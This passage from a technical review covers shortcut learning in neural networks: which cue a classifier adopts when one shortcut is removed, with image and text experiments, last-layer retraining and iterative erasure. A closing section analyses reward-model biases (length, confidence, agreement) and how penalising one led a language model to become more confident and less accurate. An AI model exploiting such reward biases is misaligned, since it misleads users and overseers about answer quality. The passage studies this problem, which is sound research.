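The model is right if the margin is above zero. Each term is what Alavi calls a cue's salience, whose definition depends on the training data. If every cue sometimes disagrees with the label, a cue's salience is the log odds that it agrees, as before. If the core feature and the remaining shortcuts always agree with the label, each one's salience is the square of its size. In that case, many sets of weights classify every training example correctly, and gradient descent approaches the set that separates the classes by the widest margin. This second definition matches the meaning of salience in the Rescorla–Wagner rule for a linear model.

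Suppose the car in an UrbanCars image has a salience of 1, the background 3 and the object 2. The margins are:

| Misleading cues | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Object | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | −4 | −1 | 1 |

When the background is removed, the model starts misclassifying images in which only the object is misleading, because they lose the 3 points the background had added to their margin. The worst margin, on images where both cues are misleading, still improves from −4 to −1. Accuracy would not show this improvement, since the model misclassifies those images before and after the removal.

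Removing a shortcut makes the model fail on a group of images if the shortcut was helping there and its salience is at least as large as the group's margin. The worst group is always the one in which every remaining shortcut is misleading. Its margin is the core's salience minus the sum of the remaining shortcuts' saliences, so it rises with each removal. The designer can stop once the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together. Starting with the most salient shortcut keeps the number of removals to a minimum. In the example, after the background is removed, the object's salience of 2 still exceeds the car's 1, so the designer has to remove both shortcuts. If the car had a salience of 2.5, removing the background would be enough.

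Alavi checked the rule on 200 randomly generated linear problems. The rule correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. When Alavi randomised the shortcut in only half of the training examples, so that the shortcut kept some of its weight, 35% of the predicted falls in accuracy occurred.

### Why nothing gains weight in the example

Removing the shortcut leaves the object's salience at 2, so this is pure unmasking. Because the model minimises cross-entropy, the best weight for each independent cue is its own log odds, whatever other cues are present.

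Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, even cues with independent errors compete. In the earlier example with X and Y, X's strength settled near 0.19, and it would rise to 0.70 if the designer then withheld Y. Under cross-entropy, withholding Y would not change X's weight.

The two accounts are much closer when the cues are redundant. Suppose the core feature has a size of 1, three shortcuts have sizes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and all four always match the label. Their saliences are the squares of these sizes, 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, so the core feature supplies 34% of the total score. Randomising the largest shortcut raises the core feature's share to 47%, the second shortcut's from 22% to 30%, and the third's from 17% to 23%. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same shares to cues learned together from zero.

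This is weight gain, but every remaining cue grows by the same factor, so the growth alone changes no answers. When both of the smaller shortcuts are misleading, the margin is 1 + 0.81 − 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.68 before the removal and 1 − 0.64 − 0.49 = −0.13 afterwards. The model fails only because it has lost the 0.81 that the removed shortcut contributed. Weight gain changes answers only if one remaining cue grows by a larger factor than the others, which a researcher can check in the scores.

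### Four artificial shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on networks that had to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph had four artificial shortcuts: a black or white corner patch, a coloured border, a faint striped grating and a slight colour tint. Each shortcut matched the animal 95% of the time. Alavi trained five new networks for each of the 16 possible sets of shortcuts to remove. Because the networks were new, none had to give up a shortcut it had already learned, so the experiment shows the effects of competition between cues but not of training history.

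With no shortcuts removed, the networks classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly but failed on every image in the worst group. The animal alone supports about 73% accuracy, and every shortcut was a stronger cue than the animal. Alavi then compared networks before and after the removal of one more shortcut, for every combination of right and misleading cues:

| The shortcut being removed | Forecast for accuracy | Average change (points) |
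|---|---|---|
| Was misleading | Rise | +28.1 |
| Was helping, while another remaining shortcut misled | Fall | −32.7 |
| Was helping, while no remaining shortcut misled | No change | −8.5 |

Of the 512 comparisons, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. The forecast of no change failed because it depends on the animal's own features favoring the correct answer. For some cats, those features favored "dog", and a helpful shortcut had kept the networks' answers correct. Most of the loss occurred when Alavi removed the last shortcut, with an average drop of 24.5 points. Other removals in that row led to a drop of only 1.8 points.

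Alavi also calculated something close to a pure unmasking forecast, adjusting each network's scores on individual images for the measured effect of the shortcut about to be removed and leaving the other cues' effects unchanged. The predicted changes in accuracy correlated at 0.85 with the actual changes in the newly trained networks, so unmasking explains most of the pattern in accuracy, but not all of it.

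### One cue that gained weight

Alavi also measured reliance directly, as the average change in a network's score when one shortcut was reversed and the others all favoured the correct answer:

| Removed | Patch | Border | Grating | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.52 | 7.37 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Patch | – | 5.65 | 3.66 | 2.56 |
| Border | 6.25 | – | 5.89 | 2.67 |
| Tint | 6.91 | 7.04 | 5.74 | – |
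| Patch and border | – | – | 6.12 | 2.95 |
| Patch, border and tint | – | – | 6.05 | – |

Alavi warns that the scale of the scores varies from run to run, so the order of the cues is more informative than their exact values. The grating and the tint had equal effects at first, but once the patch and border were gone, the grating had twice the tint's effect, a change that unmasking alone can't explain.

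Under the log-odds formula, reversing a cue that is right 95% of the time should change the score by 2 × ln 19, or about 5.9, whatever else the designer removes. The grating's effect was well below this when all four shortcuts were present, and close to it in most of the networks trained without some of the others. The effects of the patch and border began above 5.9 and fell towards it. The more conspicuous cues seem to have overshadowed the grating. One network hardly used the grating, which lowered its starting average, but the average for the other four was still only about 4.4.

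That one network is the experiment's clearest case of a cue gaining weight. Alavi's procedure for finding shortcuts, PEEL, randomises each candidate cue in turn and measures how much the network's score changes. It then removes every cue that has more effect than irrelevant edits and trains a new network. In the first round, randomising the grating changed the score by 0.08 on average, less than the irrelevant edits did. After PEEL removed the other three shortcuts, randomising the grating changed the score by 2.97. Alavi presents this as the Whac-A-Mole effect, but it differs from the loss of support in the theorem because the remaining cue became stronger.

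Whether the original network can be used to predict the next cue depends on how closely the shortcuts compete. PEEL found the shortcuts in nearly the order of their original effects, with a rank correlation of 0.96. In four of the five runs, however, it found all of them in the first round, so this figure mostly describes a ranking within a single network. A better test is a version of PEEL that removed one shortcut per round and trained a new network each time, which had a correlation of 0.88. In the run where the original network hardly used the grating, this version removed the grating before the tint, the reverse of the order predicted by their original effects (0.08 for the grating and 2.90 for the tint).

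### Eight shortcuts, with four removed

Alavi next added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog photographs and removed only the original four. On images where one or more of the new shortcuts misled and the original ones did not, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. These images fall into 15 groups according to which new shortcuts misled. Accuracy dropped significantly in 11 groups and rose in none. In the other four, only one new shortcut misled, and the other three, which indicated the correct animal, outweighed it. Removing the new shortcuts instead caused a similar fall on images where the original ones misled. So training a network to ignore four shortcuts did not teach it to ignore shortcuts in general.

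Reversing each of the remaining four now changed the score by about 15 to 17, far more than the 5.9 the formula gives. The formula therefore does not reliably predict how much a deep network relies on each one in absolute terms.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in a common test for shortcuts, which is to alter a cue and count how many answers change. With eight redundant shortcuts, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the answers, because the other seven still favoured the original answer. A version of PEEL that relied on this test found no shortcuts in three of five runs. The version that measured changes in the score found all eight in every run, and the final networks reached 71.2% accuracy on the worst group. Score changes are therefore a better guide to which cue would take over, because a cue can have a large weight before it affects any answers.

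### Photographs of birds

The effect was smaller when the core feature was stronger. Alavi pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. The background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, and Alavi fine-tuned them separately for each set of removed shortcuts:

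| Removed | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Removing either shortcut lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on images where the other was misleading, compared with about 33 points in the cat and dog experiment. The rule predicts this difference, because a strong core feature keeps most margins positive on its own. It also predicts a larger drop when the background is the shortcut that remains, since the networks relied on it more than on the watermark. All 12 consistent changes of at least one point were in the predicted direction.

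Alavi also repeated the UrbanCars experiment. Just Train Twice reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 8.3 to 1.2 points, but increased the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Randomising both shortcuts reduced these losses to 0.5 and 2.1 points, respectively.

### Edits that damage the core feature

Designers usually randomise a shortcut by editing the training images, and some edits may accidentally change the core feature. Suppose the images also carry a watermark that tends to match the label. An edit meant to replace only the background might also turn a land bird into a water bird, while the label stays "land bird". The bird then no longer matches the label and the background is random, so the watermark is the only cue that still tends to match. Training on such an image makes the classifier rely less on the bird and more on the watermark.

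In Alavi's bird experiment, when only the background was removed, making 5% of the edits faulty in this way lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. On test images in which only the bird had been swapped, the share that the networks classified by the bird also fell, from 90% to 18%.

In the linear model with noise-free data, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples was enough to reduce worst-group accuracy to zero. A model that fits every example must also fit the faulty one, and it can do so only by using the remaining shortcuts. Careless removal can therefore cause substitution through weight gain, even when the remaining shortcut would have been too weak for the model to adopt through unmasking.

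### Text classifiers

Evidence of substitution in text classifiers is weaker, because many studies measure accuracy on difficult examples without checking which cue the classifier uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, warns that a test built around known shortcuts can confirm that a model avoids them, but not whether it has switched to an unknown one.

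Much of the work uses natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard training set, pairs that share many words are often labeled "implies", and pairs with negative words such as "never" are often labeled "contradicts". A test set called HANS includes pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A classifier that relies on shared words will wrongly answer that the first implies the second.

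In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once without specifying what they were. Their method discourages overconfident answers and randomly hides parts of the input from the network's attention. On HANS, it raised the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 61.5% to 70.7%. They also tested it on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, using pairs that again shared most of their words. Accuracy on pairs with different meanings rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on pairs with the same meaning fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. The classifier may have become better at comparing meanings, or just more likely to answer "different". Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, or whether the classifier adopted a new shortcut.

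Zhao and colleagues also ran an image experiment that in effect added a shortcut instead of removing one. On misleading test images, networks trained with informative backgrounds did worst, those trained with informative watermarks did best, and those trained with both fell in between. Adding the watermark, the weaker cue, therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the background, as overshadowing predicts. They conclude that removing a weak shortcut could push a model back towards a strong one, though here too they measured accuracy and not the weight of each cue.

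One result of Alavi's test on text resembles substitution. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs in 12 ways that were supposed to preserve the label, such as adding a negation or making the second sentence longer. Training BERT on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised its accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. Another method added one kind at a time, choosing whichever changed the classifier's predictions most. It began with longer sentences in every run, and accuracy on HANS fell to 56.6%, then recovered to 62.3% as it added other kinds.

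Alavi calls the initial fall a Whac-A-Mole step, but faulty edits could also explain it. A second classifier's labels suggest that lengthening a sentence was the rewrite most likely to change the correct label. The rewrites also did little to randomise word overlap, since at most 2.1% of them produced the kind of pair that HANS uses to detect reliance on it. Alavi's procedure for finding shortcuts from a classifier's mistakes identified differences in style and sentence complexity, as well as the word "because", but never overlap or negation.

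Invariant risk minimisation doesn't require researchers to name the shortcuts. It trains on data from several environments, such as different sources of text, and favours cues that have the same relation to the label in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on text shortcuts created in three ways: the label produced the cue, a common cause produced both, or biased selection of examples linked them. The method rejected the shortcuts in each case, even when the environments differed only slightly. However, it can't detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment, and the classifier could come to rely on such a shortcut once the others are removed.

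*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measured reliance on shortcuts directly. A language model proposed cues that a classifier might use as shortcuts in MNLI, each written as a short program, such as a check for a particular word. Statistical tests narrowed these down to ten. Another language model then edited sentences to remove a cue while preserving the relation between them, and the researchers recorded how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue fell. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, relied on six. When a sentence contained several of the cues, the edit usually targeted all of them, so part of the effect credited to one cue may come from another.

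Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the classifiers on groups of examples balanced for the cues they had confirmed, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. This gain again measures accuracy rather than substitution, but the earlier measurements could help forecast substitution. BERT used the cues associated with contradiction and RoBERTa did not, although both had learned from the same MNLI examples. If a designer removed only the overlap cue, unmasking could therefore make BERT rely on negative words, but not RoBERTa, where those words would first have to gain weight.

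## Whether the next cue is already represented when the first is removed

A network that already detects fences can switch from the background to the fence by changing a few weights. Otherwise, it first has to learn what a fence looks like, which takes more data and training. Psychologists looked for similar hidden learning in rats by extinguishing the cue the rats relied on and then testing the other one, with conflicting results. Networks are easier to test because a researcher can freeze part of a network and retrain the rest.

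### Retraining only the last layer

In a deep classifier, all the layers except the last form a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers. The last layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, froze the extractor of a trained network, discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class. The new layer can only reweight what the extractor already computes, so if it classifies by the core feature, the extractor must have represented that feature before the retraining.

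Together with a simpler test, which withholds the winning cue and retrains nothing, this shows what state the losing cue was in:

| State of the losing cue | Winning cue withheld, nothing retrained | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Used but outvoted | Takes over | Takes over |
| Represented but hardly used | Little effect | Takes over |
| Not represented | Little effect | Little effect |

Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on images of birds against land or water, with the background always matching the kind of bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of test images was only 38.4%, because its predictions mostly followed the background when the two conflicted. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy to 94% without any retraining, while a network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network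 had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well as the second, perhaps because ImageNet contains many birds and pretraining had already taught the feature extractor most of what it needed.

Networks trained from scratch gave more varied results. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1, the shortcut, above a harder picture of another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the shortcut matched the class in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still identify the other digit or the clothing accurately, but not the vehicle. When the shortcut was wrong in just 1% of the training images, a new layer could identify the vehicle too, almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore the harder part of such pictures when classifying them, but these results show that the networks'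 features often still represent it.

Both tests can give misleading results. The researchers noticed that the blacked-out top digit might still count as evidence for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. And a new last layer might succeed by using features that the network had before training. The researchers compared their networks with another baseline and concluded that training had taught the networks something about the core feature.

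Last-layer retraining also raised worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, from 74.9% to 92.9% for classifying birds, from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour with gender as the shortcut, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI, and from 55.6% to 70.1% for detecting toxic comments. A leading method that trains the whole network beat it by at most 3 points on any benchmark, so the smaller gains on text don't seem to come from freezing the feature extractor.

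### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

Alavi compared last-layer retraining with full retraining in two of the experiments described earlier. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| | Original network | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, pretrained on ImageNet | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Cats and dogs, trained from scratch | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

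The new last layer achieved 92% of the improvement from full retraining for birds and 27% for cats and dogs. Alavi calls the bird result a readout failure and concludes that the cats-and-dogs network never represented the core feature.

That conclusion may be too strong. With two equally common classes, a classifier that ignored every shortcut would get about half the images right by guessing. An accuracy of 19.0% means the new layer was still following the shortcuts, even though its training data no longer rewarded this. One explanation is that the extractor had mixed the animal and the shortcuts into the same features, so the last layer couldn't use one without the other. Last-layer retraining with group labels, Kirichenko and colleagues' method, reached 43.6% in the same experiment.

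The comparison also doesn't isolate pretraining, because the cat and dog images had more shortcuts and a much weaker core feature than the bird photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with stacked pictures show that a network can represent a neglected core feature without pretraining, at least if the feature is easy enough to learn.

### Where the shortcut enters and the core feature is lost

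Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They trained two networks together that shared some layers. In one arrangement, the shared early layers learned from images with a shortcut, while the second network's later layers learned from clean images. If the second network still made extra errors on clean test images, the early layers had lost some of the core feature. In the reverse arrangement, the early layers learned from clean images and the later layers from images with the shortcut, which tests whether early layers trained on clean images exclude the shortcut.

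The researchers fine-tuned four architectures pretrained on ImageNet, dividing each into six blocks, with the final layer as the last block. When nearly all the training images contained the shortcut, letting only the final layer learn from clean images prevented 67% to 88% of the extra error the shortcut caused. In one network, a background shortcut had raised the error on clean bird images from 2.1% to 18.2%, and a final layer trained on clean images removed two thirds of that increase. Most of the remainder came from the block just before it. This supports the idea that a fine-tuned network usually keeps the core feature but gives it too little weight.

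The networks encoded the shortcut earlier, at a depth that depended on the type of shortcut. In a small vision transformer, two early blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of a digit watermark. When gender was the shortcut for predicting hair colour, the block before the final layer accounted for 59% to 65% of the encoding in all four architectures. A designer who has found the right layer for erasing one cue may therefore need a different layer for the next.

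These percentages describe blocks working together. When a single block came from a network trained on watermarked images and the others were trained on clean images, that block caused at most 10% of the extra error, because the others adapted to it.

### How an easy cue slows a harder one

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows mathematically how a network with one hidden layer can end up with a half-learned core feature. Each example in the task is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction *q* of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

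Early in training, both cues grow by a similar proportion at each step. But the shortcut is useful by itself, so it also grows by a constant amount, about √*d* times the XOR feature's. It becomes much stronger than the XOR feature before it starts to interfere with it. Gradient starvation then begins, and the growth of the XOR feature falls exponentially as the shortcut gets stronger. Pezeshki and colleagues had proved starvation only for nearly linear networks.

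If exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as *d* grows, the network classifies almost every example correctly when the shortcut agrees with the label and gets almost every exception wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut.

The outcome is different if *q* stays fixed. The exceptions then stop the shortcut from growing beyond ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), the same log odds as in Alavi's linear model, and they leave a steady error from which the network can learn XOR. In an idealised version with a single hidden unit, the XOR feature grows at a rate of

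2*q*(1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. If its weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 4.7 times as long when the shortcut is right 99% of the time as when it is right 90% of the time.

The evidence for full networks comes from simulations with ten hidden units. With enough exceptions, several units learned XOR at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. Units strong in one were weak in the other, so the network had split into two subnetworks. More exceptions led to more XOR units, but the shortcut never disappeared.

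The idealised equations suggest why the shortcut persists. The net push on it is the error on examples where it agrees with the label minus the error on the exceptions, each weighted by how common those examples are. Once the XOR feature is strong enough to classify both kinds of example confidently, both errors are close to zero, so there is little pressure to remove the shortcut. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, by contrast, a core feature that is always right would eventually take all the strength.

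LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that last-layer retraining works by finding the units that carry the core feature and giving them more weight. If so, retraining should fail when the two cues share units, as they may have in Alavi's cat and dog networks.

The timing of the removal probably matters too. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits. The networks learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit later. Adding random noise to the images preserved the reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches reduced it. If the colour were removed early, the network would therefore have learned less about the digit to fall back on. The paper's theory assumes separate subnetworks for the two cues, so it is not further evidence that they exist.

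### Erasing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, which is close to a direct experiment on succession. They applied it to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, to remove information about gender:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the gender association of each word. Its weights form a direction *w*, scaled to length 1.
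2. Erase that direction from every word's vector *x* by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*w*)*w*.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It can't use the erased direction, so it has to find another.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

The embeddings change only through the erasures, so anything a later classifier uses was there from the start. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment, and the two papers together give these accuracies:

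| Rounds | Male or female | Male, female or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 6 | – | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.4% | – |
| 12 | – | 34.9% |
| 14 | 50.5% | – |
| 35 | 49.3% | – |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

Erasing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced accuracy only to 80.7%. The classifiers evidently used cues that people had not thought of.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at which words lay closest to each direction in a set of short biographies. The first direction separated "he" and "his" from "she" and "her". The third had names such as Mark and Jon at one end and "actress" and "woman" at the other, and a later one ran from "Cisco" and "Philips" to "preschool" and "caregivers". These look like successive proxies, with pronouns first, then names, then work and family. But other directions had years or bare numbers at one end, and the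 researchers could not tell whether these reflected real differences between the biographies or noise.

There is good reason to doubt that each round finds a separate cue. Haghighatkhah and colleagues erased just one direction, the line between the average male word and the average female word, and accuracy fell to 50.6%. Suppose that photographs of cows and camels differ on average by 4 units along a background direction and 2 along a fence direction. If a classifier uses only the background, erasing the direction it uses leaves the fence cue for the next round. Erasing the combined direction (4, 2) removes both cues, because the only measurement left is twice the fence minus the background, and its average is the same for both animals. The same two cues can therefore take one round or two to remove, depending on which direction is erased first.

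The late rounds are especially hard to interpret. After 35 rounds, the embeddings' correlation with human judgements of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached almost the same correlation, 0.486 on average, by stopping after eight rounds and then erasing random directions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) adds that a single underlying quantity can be spread over many coordinates, and that the sequence of erasures depends on choices such as the classifier's loss function and the stopping rule. The early rounds are therefore reasonable evidence of what a linear layer could use next, but the number of rounds is not a count of the remaining proxies.

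An erased cue may also remain available to a more powerful learner. After 35 rounds of erasure, a small nonlinear network could still recover a word's gender association with 85.0% accuracy. If a designer erases a cue in the middle of a deep network, the later layers might also recover it.

### When the removed cue becomes useful again

Animals often relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, so extinction must leave some trace of the original learning. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts no faster relearning once a cue's strength has reached zero. A two-layer network can behave more like the animals, because a cue's strength is the product of a feature weight and a readout weight, and a designer can reduce one without reducing the other.

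In the two-layer model from earlier, with a single cue of size 1 whose strength starts at 0.001, gradient descent needs 3.45 units of time to bring the cue to half its full strength. When training is complete, both weights are 1. If the designer then retrains only the last layer until the readout weight is zero, the feature weight stays at 1. When the cue becomes useful again, it returns to half its full strength in 0.60 units, about a sixth of the original time.

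If the designer instead retrains both layers on data in which the cue is random and other cues predict the outcome, the two weights shrink together, more and more slowly as they get smaller. After 50 units of time, the cue's strength is still about 0.01, ten times its starting value. If the other cues then disappear and this one becomes useful again, relearning takes about a third less time than the original learning did. The calculation therefore predicts faster relearning after either treatment, and much faster relearning when only the last layer has changed.

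Kirichenko and colleagues describe a network in which a weakened cue did return. Its makers had trained it on ordinary ImageNet photographs together with copies repainted to make texture useless, and then fine-tuned it on the ordinary photographs alone. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another:

| Training | Images classified by shape |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% |
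| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 34.7% |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 20.5% |

Texture had regained all its influence on the fine-tuned network, but the network still classified ordinary, artistic and corrupted images better than the standard one did. It had probably kept the better shape features it learned from the repainted images. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that its last layer had simply gone back to giving texture more weight.

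This is weak evidence about reacquisition. Half of the earlier training used ordinary photographs, so texture remained useful, and a measurement at the end of fine-tuning can't show how quickly the networks returned to using it. A better test could use Park and colleagues' networks as a control group, since they took up texture within a single pass without having relied on it before. The comparison group would be networks that had learned the texture, lost it through randomised training and then been exposed to it again. If they relearned the texture faster than the control group learned it, that would be the network equivalent of rapid reacquisition.

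A cue that the designer only withheld, like the box in Lubana and colleagues' experiment, doesn't need relearning at all.

### Where pretraining helps and hurts the forecasts

Pretraining can make a network behave more like the learner that the conditioning rule describes. If the feature extractor hardly changes during fine-tuning, each cue keeps a roughly fixed size and most of the learning takes place in a linear layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores for a bird photograph were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background shown separately. Before removing any cue, a designer could therefore measure what each remaining one contributes and forecast which would be unmasked.

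The forecasts are less reliable for cues that are new to the task. The rule assumes such a cue starts from nothing, but a pretrained extractor may already represent it in full. The network can then adopt the cue as fast as the last layer can learn. That can be fast, since Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor.

Salience rankings from networks trained from scratch, such as Scimeca and colleagues', may not carry over to pretrained networks either. A pretrained network has already learned much of what it needs to detect each cue, so a cue that is hard to learn from scratch may be as easy to use as any other.

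Proxies can have this head start too, not just core features. If the extractor represents both a bird and a watermark, and the new data make only the background useless, a new last layer can use the watermark as readily as the bird. Last-layer retraining is attractive as a repair because it is fast, but that speed also lets the learner adopt the next proxy quickly.

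## Correcting one bias in a reward model

A reward model may score an answer higher for being longer, more confident or more agreeable, even if it is no better. If a designer corrects only one of these biases, the language model trained on its scores may exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives a mathematical account of this problem and reports an experiment in which penalising length made a model more confident and less accurate.

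### How a reward model learns to favour style

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or another language model, has chosen the better one. Training raises the scores of features that are more common in the chosen answers, whether or not those features were the reason for the choice.

*Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that this happens with several features of style. Arduin Findeis and colleagues had a language model label pairs by a rule that favours longer answers, and its labels matched about 57% of the human choices in two datasets. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. People also tend to rate answers lower for expressing uncertainty, and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. When Jixuan Leng and colleagues added a confidence rating to otherwise identical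 answers, reward models gave higher scores to the more confident versions.

Formatting can also mislead a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the example of two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is longer, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", yet a reward model scored it slightly higher (−3.03 against −3.05).

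These features have some value, since a long answer may contain more information. Yuyan Bu and colleagues tested a method that balances the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the reward model's failure rate more than doubled. Correcting for length can therefore remove part of the quality the designer wanted.

### Subtracting one feature

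The correction starts with a regression on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit data. The designer finds the weights *g* that best predict the reward model's score *r* from measured features φ, such as length, confidence and agreement. To remove feature *i*, the designer subtracts its contribution from the score of each answer *y* to each prompt *x*:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢφᵢ(x, y)

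Suppose that 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) add 0.5 to the score when the other features stay the same. The correction then subtracts 0.5 for every 100 tokens. Repeating the regression on the same data will always give length a weight of exactly zero, so the correction always passes this check. The other features keep the same weights in the reward.

The language model, however, learns from its own answers rather than from the audit data. Training usually maximises the reward *r* minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Answers that were rare or absent in the audit data can become common.

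*Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates the difference with a correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. With the answers to all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But each model chose only between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Two models made slightly worse choices after the correction, and two others made slightly better ones.

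### Why audit data cannot reveal the outcome

To classify a correction, the researchers compare two trained language models, one that learned from the original score and one that learned from the corrected score:

| True quality | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
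| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Any change in another proxy counts here, even a fall. This is broader than substitution in the sense used so far.

The researchers prove that no score calculated from the audit data can reliably distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the data include the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a reward model that gives equal weight to length, a second proxy and quality, and audit data in which these three features are uncorrelated. The designer removes length from the reward and trains one of four starting models, which differ in how length is related to the other features in their answers. With β set to 1, the results are:

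| Correlation of length with second proxy | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second proxy | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, reward model and correction are the same in every row, so any score based on them is too. More audit data would not help, because the outcome depends on the starting model.

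The designer can distinguish the outcomes by sampling answers from both trained models and measuring the answers' true quality and other proxies. A second theorem proves that these measurements are enough. The designer can approximate this with less compute by sampling many answers from the starting model and taking the ones that the original and corrected reward models each score highest. Both methods require a trustworthy measure of quality and cover only the proxies on the designer's list.

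Audit scores can still be useful, even though the first theorem shows that they can fail. Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and found that accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting behaviour moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the reward models chose among finished answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. The theorem also has an exception when the audit data come from the starting model and the designer knows β. The designer can then estimate the outcome by giving more weight to answers that training would make more common. These estimates are unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

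Tests that only check how a reward model ranks answers also miss changes in the scale of its scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the language model then trains as if β had doubled. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can alter how strongly the language model optimises everything else.

### How correlation steers the outcome

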